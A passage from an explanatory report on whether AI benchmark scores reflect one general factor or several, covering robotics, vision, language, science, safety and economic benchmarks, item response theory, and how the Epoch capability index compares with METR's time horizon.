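| ERQA and MindCube | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.73 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| ERQA and CV-Bench | 0.73 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| VSI-Bench and BLINK | 0.00 | −0.36 | −0.43 |

Ten of the 12 benchmarks are multiple choice. The other two, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, require a model to point to a place in an image by giving its coordinates. Their residual factor could therefore reflect skill at finding the right place or just practice at writing coordinates in the expected form. A multiple-choice version, in which the model picks one of four marked spots, would help separate these explanations.

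Format is a less likely explanation for the other two surviving pairs. One pair is ERQA, which tests planning a robot's actions, and MindCube, which tests combining several views of a scene. Both are multiple choice, but so are eight other benchmarks whose scores agree less with theirs. The same applies to the other pair, EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both test questions about positions in a single image.

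BLINK, a test of visual perception that often uses several images at once, had the weakest correlations with the other benchmarks. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that a benchmark can look distinct because it is noisy. Chance in the choice of BLINK's 3,807 questions would move a score by less than one point, which is too little to explain the weak correlations when the models' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Inconsistent testing could be a more serious source of noise, because most of the scores in the matrix come from developers' reports and papers, which sometimes give different scores for the same model.

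The negative correlation between BLINK and VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about videos, is weak evidence of a trade-off. With 41 models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.6 to −0.06, and the most negative of 66 correlations could easily be that low by chance.

The robotics benchmarks contain a few narrow residual factors but little sign of a broad one. None of the 12 benchmarks involves a physical robot, so these scores couldn't reveal a factor for moving objects successfully, even if one exists.

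### Vision

Recognizing what is in an image and reasoning about it may be partly separate abilities in models that answer questions about images. *DatBench* (2026) compared 26 models with between 1 and 10 billion parameters on nine visual capabilities. Charts, mathematics and general image questions formed one cluster, with a correlation of 0.90 between charts and general questions. Reading text in images, spatial reasoning and diagrams formed a second cluster.

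A few correlations were negative, which *DatBench* interprets as a conflict between reasoning and perception. The most negative was −0.29, between locating objects and understanding documents. With 26 models, its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.61 to 0.11, so the two skills could also be unrelated or slightly positively related.

Some visual benchmarks hardly test vision. Models could answer over 70% of the questions in *DatBench*'s general category without the image. For example, they can guess a toilet's color because most toilets are white. The final version of *DatBench* excludes such questions, but a "vision" factor extracted from the original benchmarks would partly measure reasoning about text.

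Training experiments point to a possible cause of separate factors. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) found that visual reasoning comes mainly from pretraining on text. Perception depends more on later training with images and on the vision encoder, the component that converts an image into a form the language model can use. A developer can improve one without much improving the other, which would make the two abilities vary separately across models.

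A more direct way to separate perception from reasoning is to keep the problem the same and change how the model receives it. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) does this with geometry problems. One version requires only reading something visible in the diagram, such as a labelled angle. Another replaces the diagram with a complete description in words, and a third requires both seeing and reasoning. Comparing scores on the three versions isolates perception much better than comparing benchmarks that also differ in subject and difficulty.

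Tests designed for people correlate with AI benchmarks in some studies but not in others. Haznitrama and colleagues tested only ten models and found almost no correlation between scores on pattern puzzles shown as images and average scores on standard benchmarks. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) adapted a wider set of human visual tests and found a correlation of 0.81 with MMMU-Pro, a collection of image questions from many academic subjects. These results are compatible if visual tests measure something in common that text benchmarks don't.

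*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 13 document tasks, including transcribing a page, answering questions about it and extracting names. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66. Controlling for each model's overall quality reduced it to 0.09, although tasks of the same type were still correlated. There seems to be no broad document skill beyond overall quality, only narrower ones such as transcription.

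Another explanation for the transcription factor is that three of the 45 models specialise in reading text from images, and some of them do little else. One of them, dots.ocr, scored 75.6 on transcription but 0.3 on extracting names because it answers every request with its own description of the page layout. Part of the apparent gap between transcribing and understanding is therefore a failure to follow instructions. Repeating the analysis without these three models would show how much of the factor depends on them.

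A Qwen model wrote the questions and reference answers, and Qwen models averaged 7.8 points more than other models of the same size. Their advantage was 8.7 points on tasks scored by comparing replies with the reference answers, but 2.7 points on the two tasks scored in other ways. Gabburo and colleagues conclude that Qwen models gain partly from writing like the model that produced the references. With only two tasks for comparison, it is hard to rule out that Qwen models are simply better at the tasks that use references. But a stylistic advantage would raise the same models' scores on many tasks at once, so researchers could mistake it for a skill in a factor analysis.

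### Languages

Within a single language, benchmarks tend to follow one factor, as they do in English. Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested 83 models on eight Danish tasks, including citizenship questions, news summaries and judging the mood of tweets. One principal component accounted for 75% of the variance. They also ran the same factor analysis on other sets of benchmarks:

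| Set of benchmarks | Models | Tasks | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, their own | 83 | 8 | 93% | 7% |
| Danish, ScandEval | 199 | 8 | 88% | 12% |
| All of ScandEval | 199 | 24 | 77% | 16% |
| English, HELM Lite | 90 | 10 | 78% | 19% |
| English, Open LLM Leaderboard | 2,859 | 6 | 97% | 3% |

These percentages are higher than the 75% because they appear to be shares of the common variance, not the total.

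Strong factors in Danish and English could be the same factor or two different ones. The Danish ranking correlated at only about 0.5 with two English leaderboards, but this is weak evidence for a separate Danish skill because the comparisons involved just 12 and 15 models, with intervals from −0.2 to 0.8 and from 0 to 0.8. The ranking agreed better with Danish speakers' preferences, at about 0.8 across 18 models.

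A language factor requires some models to be unusually good at that language for their general ability. Large differences in average score between languages don't show whether such a factor exists, because correlations ignore averages, and a language that is equally hard for every model produces no factor. In the document study, German was the weakest of five languages for 42 of the 45 models, and the gap between the best and worst language was about 5 points for small and large models alike.

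Models mostly agree on which languages are hard. *DEPART* (2026) compared seven models on Belebele, a reading test, in 62 languages. Their agreement was 0.696 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.65 between two models. Training data is a likely reason, since *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on the grammar of more than 2,600 languages and found that accuracy was strongly correlated with the amount of digital material available for each language.

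Specialised models provide better evidence of separate language skills. In *MuBench* (2025), a test in 61 languages, the Babel and Sailor2 models did noticeably better in the language groups their developers had targeted, but often did worse in others. A factor for those groups would partly reflect which developers chose to work on them, much as Epoch AI's second component is associated with Claude models.

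Translation adds another complication because it may change the question. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted a separate item response model for each language to the answers of about 100 AI models. For school mathematics problems in 11 languages, question difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.50 between languages, with 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination, which measures how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker AI models, had an average correlation of only about 0.10.

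Dhar and colleagues traced much of this instability to questions that became easier or harder in translation. A low correlation between two language versions can therefore come from faulty or culturally awkward translations rather than differences in the models' language skills. Science and medicine questions were more stable than humanities and business questions, probably because science and medicine depend less on language.

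On the mathematics problems, scores in languages with little training data seem to separate from scores in other languages. Models' scores in European languages clustered tightly, while those in Telugu and Swahili were the most isolated. But all the models had under 20 billion parameters, and many may have scored near zero in those two languages, which would weaken the correlations. On a translated version of MMLU, Swahili scores clustered with those in European languages, so their separation may depend on the test.

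A convincing analysis would test the same models on several kinds of task in each language. If models that did unexpectedly well on Swahili mathematics also did unexpectedly well on Swahili reading and summarising, a Swahili factor would be hard to attribute to one bad translation. Using tasks originally written in Swahili would also rule out a shared translator as the cause.

### Science

Science benchmarks usually report scores by subject, as though chemistry and physics were separate abilities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested whether subjects are separate abilities on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They used 29 models and 428 text-only, multiple-choice questions in eight subject groups, which also include mathematics and the humanities.

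The questions did not group by subject. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the first three principal components. Simulated models with just one ability gave 3.1% on average, and only values above 4.2% would have been unusual. In simulations where the subjects relied on two or three separate abilities, the test detected them 79% of the time when the abilities correlated at 0.8, but usually missed them when they correlated at 0.9.

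However, the models' rankings changed between subjects more than a single ability would predict. The median rank correlation between pairs of subjects was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in the single-ability simulations, and only 0.6% of those simulations gave a value that low. Guessing may have contributed to the difference, because the models answered only 17% of the questions correctly on average and the simulations did not account for lucky guesses.

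A factor could also cut across subjects. A chemistry question might require recalling a known property of a compound or working out how to make it, so recall and problem solving could be separate abilities even if chemistry and biology are not. Sharma and colleagues tested only for differences between subjects, so they would have missed such a factor. The science axis of the four-axis model described earlier doesn't separate recall from problem solving either, because it combines graduate-level science questions with research mathematics. Evidence on laboratory skills is weaker still, since a written question can't show whether a model could run an experiment.

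Analysts can also specify the groups in advance and then test whether the data fit them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fixes the pattern of loadings to match the subject groups defined by MMLU's designers. The same method would work for recall and problem solving if experts first labelled each question.

### Finding a factor inside a benchmark

A benchmark's total score can combine two abilities that an analyst could separate using results on individual questions. Suppose half the questions depend on ability A and half on an unrelated ability B, so that the total correlates at 0.71 with each. If all the other benchmarks in the table measure only A, half the variance in this benchmark's total appears unique to it, and the analyst can't tell whether that half is noise or a skill. Question-level results would show that scores on the B questions correlate with one another but not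 with scores on the A questions.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, looks for such patterns. It uses multidimensional item response theory, which applies a formula like that of the four-axis model to single questions. With two abilities, the usual form is

p = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where the discriminations a₁ and a₂ take the place of the loadings and show how much the question depends on each ability. A question with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0 depends only on the first ability, and one with a₁ = a₂ = 1 depends equally on both.

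Ai2 fitted the method to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that test reasoning and ten from Ai2's safety suite. Without information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

Several benchmarks did not fit their labels:

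| Benchmark | Intended subject | What BenchMIRT found |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | Follows reasoning much more than safety |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Harmful requests follow safety, harmless ones reasoning |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Most questions follow safety, but copyright questions much less so |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security | Better reasoning goes with lower scores |

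The WMDP result makes sense given Ai2's scoring, which counts a failure to provide dangerous knowledge as success. The result also suggests that this kind of scientific knowledge largely follows the general factor. On WildJailbreak, averaging can hide differences in how models handle harmful and harmless requests. If the two types are equally common, a model that handles 90% of the harmful requests and 50% of the harmless ones correctly gets the same average as a model that handles 50% of the harmful and 90% of the harmless ones correctly.

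The two dimensions partly reflect which benchmarks Ai2 included. A set of reasoning and safety benchmarks is likely to produce a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and repeating the fit on the same data doesn't show that other benchmarks would give the same result. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found three factors in eight safety benchmarks taken by 192 models, so safety itself may be more than one dimension. If the same program scores refusals on several benchmarks, its errors could also contribute to a safety factor.

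Extra dimensions can be hard to name. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed HarmBench separately, using 81 models' answers to 398 questions. One dimension was not enough to explain the answers, but the analysis did not show what the additional dimensions measured.

An analyst could use the same method to look for a chemistry factor, for example, by pooling chemistry questions from benchmarks with different formats, graders and authors, then checking whether the questions still shared a dimension after controlling for general ability. A shared dimension across such different tests would be much stronger evidence of a chemistry skill than a high correlation between two similar tests. The analyst would need models that are better or worse at chemistry than their general ability predicts, and their answers to individual questions.

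### Claiming progress in a domain

When a domain has a residual factor, progress on the general factor is an unreliable guide to progress in that domain. If a robotics benchmark correlates at 0.8 with general capability, a model that is one standard deviation more capable than another in general should score 0.8 standard deviations higher on robotics. But if the residual differences between models are normally distributed, the more capable model would score lower about one time in six.

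The average of the 12 physical AI benchmarks follows general capability so closely that it could rise every year without any progress specific to robotics. Models would still be answering more spatial questions correctly, which is a real improvement. But to show that robotics skills were advancing beyond the general trend, an analyst would have to show that the residuals were rising too.

Residual factors in these domains are also narrow, so a gain on one benchmark may be weak evidence of progress in the rest of its field. Better scores on both Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench are good evidence of progress in pointing, or at least in writing coordinates, but not in planning a robot's actions. Counting the two benchmarks separately also affects model rankings. When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged this pair into one score and did the same for EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, 22 of the 51 models moved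 three or more places.

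## Can one AI metric validate another because both load on the same factor?

People who follow AI progress often see two metrics rise together and conclude that both are sound. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are a common example. The reasoning usually goes unstated, but it needs something like these steps:

1. Both metrics have high loadings on the same factor.
2. That factor is capability.
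3. Whatever else affects the two metrics, such as faulty questions, affects each one independently.
4. The relation between each metric and the factor stays the same as models improve.
5. Therefore, when the metrics agree, each confirms that the other measures progress in capability.

A table of correlations can support the claim about high loadings. The other premises need separate evidence, and any of them can be false even when the metrics are highly correlated.

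### What two loadings of 0.9 leave open

Suppose each metric has a loading of 0.9 on the factor and the two have nothing else in common. They correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and 19% of the variance in each is unique to it. If scores follow a normal distribution, the metrics will put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 80% of the time. The unique part has a standard deviation of √0.19 = 0.44, so on each metric about a quarter of models will score at least half a standard deviation above or below what the factor predicts.

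The unique part can also grow. Suppose the factor rises by one standard deviation in a year, which raises both metrics by 0.9. That same year, developers improve a skill that only the first metric measures, such as keeping track of a long task, and every new model gains another 0.4 on that metric. The first metric has risen by 1.3 and the second by 0.9, so progress looks 44% faster on the first.

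The rankings don't show this. Every new model received the same bonus, so the order of the year's models is unchanged and their scores still correlate at 0.81. New models also still beat old ones on both metrics. An analyst who pools several years would probably attribute the bonus to the general factor, because it rises with release date as everything else does.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

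In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two requirements for deciding what a test measures. Tests of the same thing should agree even when they use different methods (convergent validity). Tests of different things should agree less, even when they use the same method (discriminant validity). Two metrics with high loadings on one factor satisfy the first requirement at best. If tests of trivia and image reading agree with a capability index just as well as the time horizon does, the time horizon's agreement with the index is little evidence about long tasks in particular.

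Desai and colleagues adapted both requirements to AI benchmarks. They grouped their 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, by the concept each is supposed to measure. They then dropped four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

Capability benchmarks mostly met the first requirement but failed the second, because only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Safety benchmarks often failed the first, since rankings on two tests of bias or of refusal could be unrelated or even opposed. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the tests are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several parts.

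For each pair of benchmarks, they also predicted individual held-out answers twice, once giving each model a single ability and once giving it a separate ability for each benchmark. The table shows how much the separate abilities raised the AUC, the same measure of accuracy that *AI Cartography* used.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
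| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Modelling separate abilities helped less for a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test than for two reasoning tests, so the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" don't mark a clear boundary in these data. The largest gain, for refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, is harder to interpret. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalise it for declining harmless ones, so a cautious model does well on the first and badly on the second. The one-ability formula cannot represent a negative relation, so a single tendency to refuse could produce both sets of scores and still make separate abilities look necessary.

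The results also don't prove that knowledge and reasoning are one skill. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor first. If the general factor explained 80% of the variance in each benchmark and a skill shared only within each group explained another 5%, correlations would be 0.85 within groups and 0.80 between them. With 53 models, many of them related, that difference would be easy to miss.

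### Shared formats and shared errors

Two metrics can correlate because the same irrelevant factor affects both. Suppose two tests each load 0.7 on capability and 0.6 on skill with a certain answer format. Their correlation will be 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85. This is higher than the 0.81 in the first example, even though capability accounts for only 49% of the variance in each test.

Desai and colleagues found signs of such an effect among their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers compared with a key, and free answers marked by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks judged by a language model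 and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient was no longer above zero.

Format and concept are hard to separate completely because most refusal benchmarks use free-form answers that a judge must read. However, SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with the other refusal tests. Similarly, scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more than scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

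Some benchmarks may be mislabeled. BBQ, the test of stereotypes that followed reasoning in Ai2's analysis, also correlated more strongly here with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model, so a company could present better reasoning as a reduction in bias.

### Checking an index against its own inputs

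An index will correlate with the benchmarks used to build it. Epoch AI writes that its index "unsurprisingly" correlates well with them. Even an average of ten uncorrelated benchmarks would correlate with each of them at about 0.32 (1/√10). If the ten benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.5, each will correlate with the average of all ten at 0.74, but with the average of the other nine at 0.67. Leaving the tested benchmark out of the index is the fairer check, and it matters more when the index contains few benchmarks.

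Two indexes can also share inputs without either containing the other. The capability scale in Zhu's study of AI prices has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models. But the scale is fitted to scores from Epoch AI's benchmark database, so the correlation mainly shows that two similar formulas give similar results on overlapping data. Zhu calls this comparison the least informative part of the study's validity checks and says almost any competent measure of capability would pass it.

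METR's time horizon is an input to the current Epoch index, so agreement between the two is also partly circular. But the index has 59 benchmarks, so the horizon may have little influence on most models' scores.

### Does the second metric add anything?

A metric may also be valuable for what it adds to existing metrics. The psychologist Lee Sechrest proposed testing for this, known as incremental validity, in 1963. The analyst predicts an outcome that matters, such as how much useful work a model does for a company, from the existing metric alone and then from both metrics together.

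Suppose the index and the time horizon each correlate at 0.7 with that outcome and at 0.81 with each other. Either one alone explains 49% of the variance in the outcome. Together they explain

2 × 0.7² / (1 + 0.81) = 54%

The second metric adds five percentage points, whereas it would add 49 if the two were uncorrelated. A high correlation therefore makes the metrics seem to confirm each other well, but it also limits how much the second can add. Whether five points justify the extra work depends on the decision, and METR's evaluations take one to two weeks per model.

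### Economic benchmarks: one factor or several?

Researchers rarely have an outside measure of useful work for many models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu adapted the idea to use only leaderboard scores. The data come from Artificial Analysis in July 2026 and cover 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Of the 12 benchmarks, Zhu classed four as economic because they imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work at a command line), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (using tools to help a customer). The main tests use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

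Zhu set the thresholds before looking at the scores:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% |
| That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% |
| Date adjustment shrinks its share | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points (interval −5.3 to 32.7) |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It keeps only one factor |
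| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval above zero | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) |

The shares come from a three-factor solution, since a single factor would hold 100% of the common variance by definition. Zhu reports that the third hypothesis was narrowly missed, but its interval is so wide that a pass would have been hardly more informative than the miss.

As with Haznitrama and colleagues' benchmarks, a dominant first factor made a second one very hard to detect. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12. The second was 0.91, but it would have needed to exceed 1.57, or 64% of the remaining variance, for parallel analysis to keep a second factor. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor after Zhu adjusted the scores for release date.

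When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, with loadings of 0.50 to 1.01. Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82) and AA-Omniscience, the closed-book knowledge test (0.69), also loaded most heavily on that factor, so "economic" is a doubtful name for it.

In the predictive test, Zhu predicted each economic benchmark's scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time from four fifths of the configurations and tested the predictions on the remaining fifth, so the scores being predicted did not influence the factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large weights, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in economic scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. The difference in squared error, 0.037, was almost the same (0.038) with only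 one configuration per model.

Three of the four economic benchmarks individually showed a clear gain, while the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero. The result also held with two, four or five factors, but it reversed with two decision-tree methods. Using factors instead of the average raised the squared error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting.

This reversal doesn't refute the linear result, because the tree methods predicted worse than ridge regression with either set of inputs. It probably occurs because the useful information is in a weighted sum of the three factors, which a linear formula finds directly. A tree splits on one factor at a time and needs many more than 96 cases to approximate that sum. Consistent with this, the first factor alone explained only 11% of the variance in economic scores. Still, the gain is weaker evidence because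 it depends on the prediction method.

The gain also wasn't specific to the economic benchmarks, since it averaged slightly more (0.048) on the eight others. The data therefore contain more than one dimension, and a single index misses some of what the benchmarks have in common. But the results don't show that the economic benchmarks add information of their own. When Zhu predicted Terminal-Bench v2.1, for example, Terminal-Bench Hard was still among the predictors, so similar benchmarks may account for part of the gain. Zhu did not run the stricter test of withholding all four economic benchmarks at once.

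### A two-test protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu recommends that the creators of a new benchmark run both kinds of test, using the scores and release dates that a leaderboard already publishes:

1. Remove the release-date trend from every benchmark, fit correlated factors to what remains, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Hold the new benchmark out and predict its scores from the others, once with their average and once with several factors re-estimated in every round. Check whether the interval for the gain excludes zero, and report tree methods beside the linear one.

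Zhu interprets a benchmark that passes both tests as measuring a new construct. One that passes only the predictive test shares something with the other benchmarks beyond the general index, and one that passes neither measures the general trend of progress again.

The last conclusion is too strong. Suppose a new benchmark is the first to test repairing machinery with a physical robot, and no existing benchmark tests anything similar. Several factors will predict its scores no better than the average does, and one benchmark alone cannot form a factor, so it would fail both tests because it is new. A benchmark with mostly random scores would also fail both, though repeated runs would help to rule out noise. Zhu accepts that a benchmark with no similar benchmarks needs an outside criterion.

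A new benchmark can also pass the predictive test because it is redundant. If three factors from the other benchmarks predicted its scores perfectly, it could pass easily, and nobody would need to run it. The protocol is better for showing that a single average is too simple than for showing that a new benchmark is worth having.

### The Epoch index against METR's time horizon

Ho and colleagues compared an early version of the index with METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models with both figures to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the other 40% for testing. The line explained 85% of the variance. In minutes, it is

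time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65 on that scale, the formula gives about three hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The index did better than most single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75% of the variance, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon, even though its tasks resemble METR's more than most benchmarks' tasks do. These figures are erratic with so few models. The test of the index itself seems to have used about ten models, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 96%.

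Much of the agreement could arise because both metrics rise over time. Explaining 85% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. If both metrics correlated at 0.9 with release date, their correlation among models released at the same time would be about 0.59, and one would explain only 35% of the variance in the other. A random split into fitting and test models doesn't address this, because both groups span the same years.

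Predicting the results of new models is a harder test. In December 2025, according to Aigazine, Epoch AI used its index to predict the time horizons of three recent models, with a formula that explained 92% of the variance in METR's earlier results. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, did something similar for later Anthropic models. It used a version of the index that Anthropic calculates partly from private benchmarks, and its fit for the 50% horizon was above 99%.

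| Model | Success rate | Forecast | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 3.5 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | 40.3 hours | Above 16 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours |

The forecasts were right about the ratio of GPT-5.2's horizon to Claude Opus 4.5's, about 1.35 to 1, but both horizons were nearly twice as long as predicted. The figure for GPT-5.2 comes from *AGI Progress Journal* (2026) and predates METR's March 2026 correction. The same journal gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, and later sources put it at about 12. If the correction lowered GPT-5.2's horizon by the same proportion, its actual horizon was about 1.6 times the forecast.

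At the index's launch, Epoch AI found that about five index points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. On that basis, an error of a factor of 1.9 is equivalent to 4.6 index points, or four months of progress at the recent rate. That is small on a graph that begins in 2019, but large compared with the gaps between the leading models. METR's own uncertainty is also large for horizons this long, so the forecasts may not account for all of the error.

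For Mythos Preview, the error was in the opposite direction, most likely because the forecast and the measurement concern different versions of the model. METR tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's index score was for the version released on 7 April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which alone lowered the 80% forecast from 5.5 to 4.6 hours. METR could not test the 50% forecast with the tasks it had then, because the longest takes people 30 hours.

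### Did both metrics speed up for the same reason?

Epoch AI reports that growth in its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. That is reasonable if it means only that both sped up in the same year. But if each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a fixed number of index points, both should have accelerated by the same percentage. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that a doubling has corresponded to 1.9 / 1.4 = 1.36 times as many index points since the accelerations as before them. Both percentages are uncertain, but the relation was probably less stable than a single straight line suggests.

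The two accelerations could also share an artefact, because the later tests in both metrics separate models more sharply. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports that measured progress in METR's data speeds up once models have solved about a quarter of the tasks, which is where the very short ones end. It also reports that editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

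The index's tests changed in a similar way. Many of the benchmarks added from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which arrived at the same time, are strongest in these areas. Researchers began, in the essay's phrase, "giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". This could have tilted both metrics toward what the new models did best.

These objections have good replies. METR timed people on its tasks without using any AI results, so the link between human time and difficulty for AI is a finding, not something built into the metric. The index estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so newer, steeper benchmarks don't necessarily exaggerate progress. The essay accepts that the formula may have accounted for the change correctly, and that older benchmarks may look less steep only because most recent models score near the maximum on them.

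A benchmark whose tasks stayed the same throughout would be a better test of the acceleration. WeirdML is one, and it showed no acceleration, but it is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply than most, so an acceleration might not show up in its scores. The acceleration may well be real, but the two metrics are weaker evidence for it than two independent observations would be.

### The same ranking with a different rate of growth

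Zhu's study of AI prices shows why a measured growth rate can change while the ranking stays almost fixed. List prices alone don't reveal how fast prices fall for a given level of capability, because developers tend to charge about as much for a better new model as for the one it replaces. Zhu therefore estimated how much more customers are charged for each extra unit of capability (the price gradient) and subtracted the value of the improvement:

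change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price − gradient × change in average capability

All terms use the logarithm of price. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average price rose by 0.07 a year, so the entire fall in quality-adjusted prices comes from the capability term.

Ten benchmarks link the older and newer ends of Zhu's capability scale. Six of them behaved differently for models from different years, in a way that could indicate leaked test questions. Zhu refitted the scale without those six and compared the results for 496 models.

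| Linking benchmarks | Rise in average capability | Median price gradient | Annual fall in log price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.48 standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Without the six | 1.55 standard deviations | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The two scales rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998. But the gradient depends on the distances between models, which can change even when their order doesn't. For example, three models could score 0, 1 and 3 on one scale and 0, 2 and 3 on the other. Removing the six benchmarks changed the spacing enough to halve the gradient, and the annual fall in price went from 59% to 32%.

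The size of the shift depends on how one allows for error in the capability estimates. Without any allowance, as in the table, the rate shifts by 0.51 a year (interval 0.30 to 0.74). A standard correction reduces the shift to 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59). The method Zhu chose in advance gives 0.17, with an interval of −0.32 to 0.67, which includes zero. (The 0.49 in Zhu's benchmark study comes from an earlier version of the price study.) Zhu also chose the six benchmarks using the same study's checks, so the comparison can't show which rate is correct.

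A company choosing between models would nearly always pick the same model with either scale. But a statistics office adjusting official prices for better AI would have to decide whether prices fell by about a third a year or by more than half, and the rank correlation between the scales would not help it decide.
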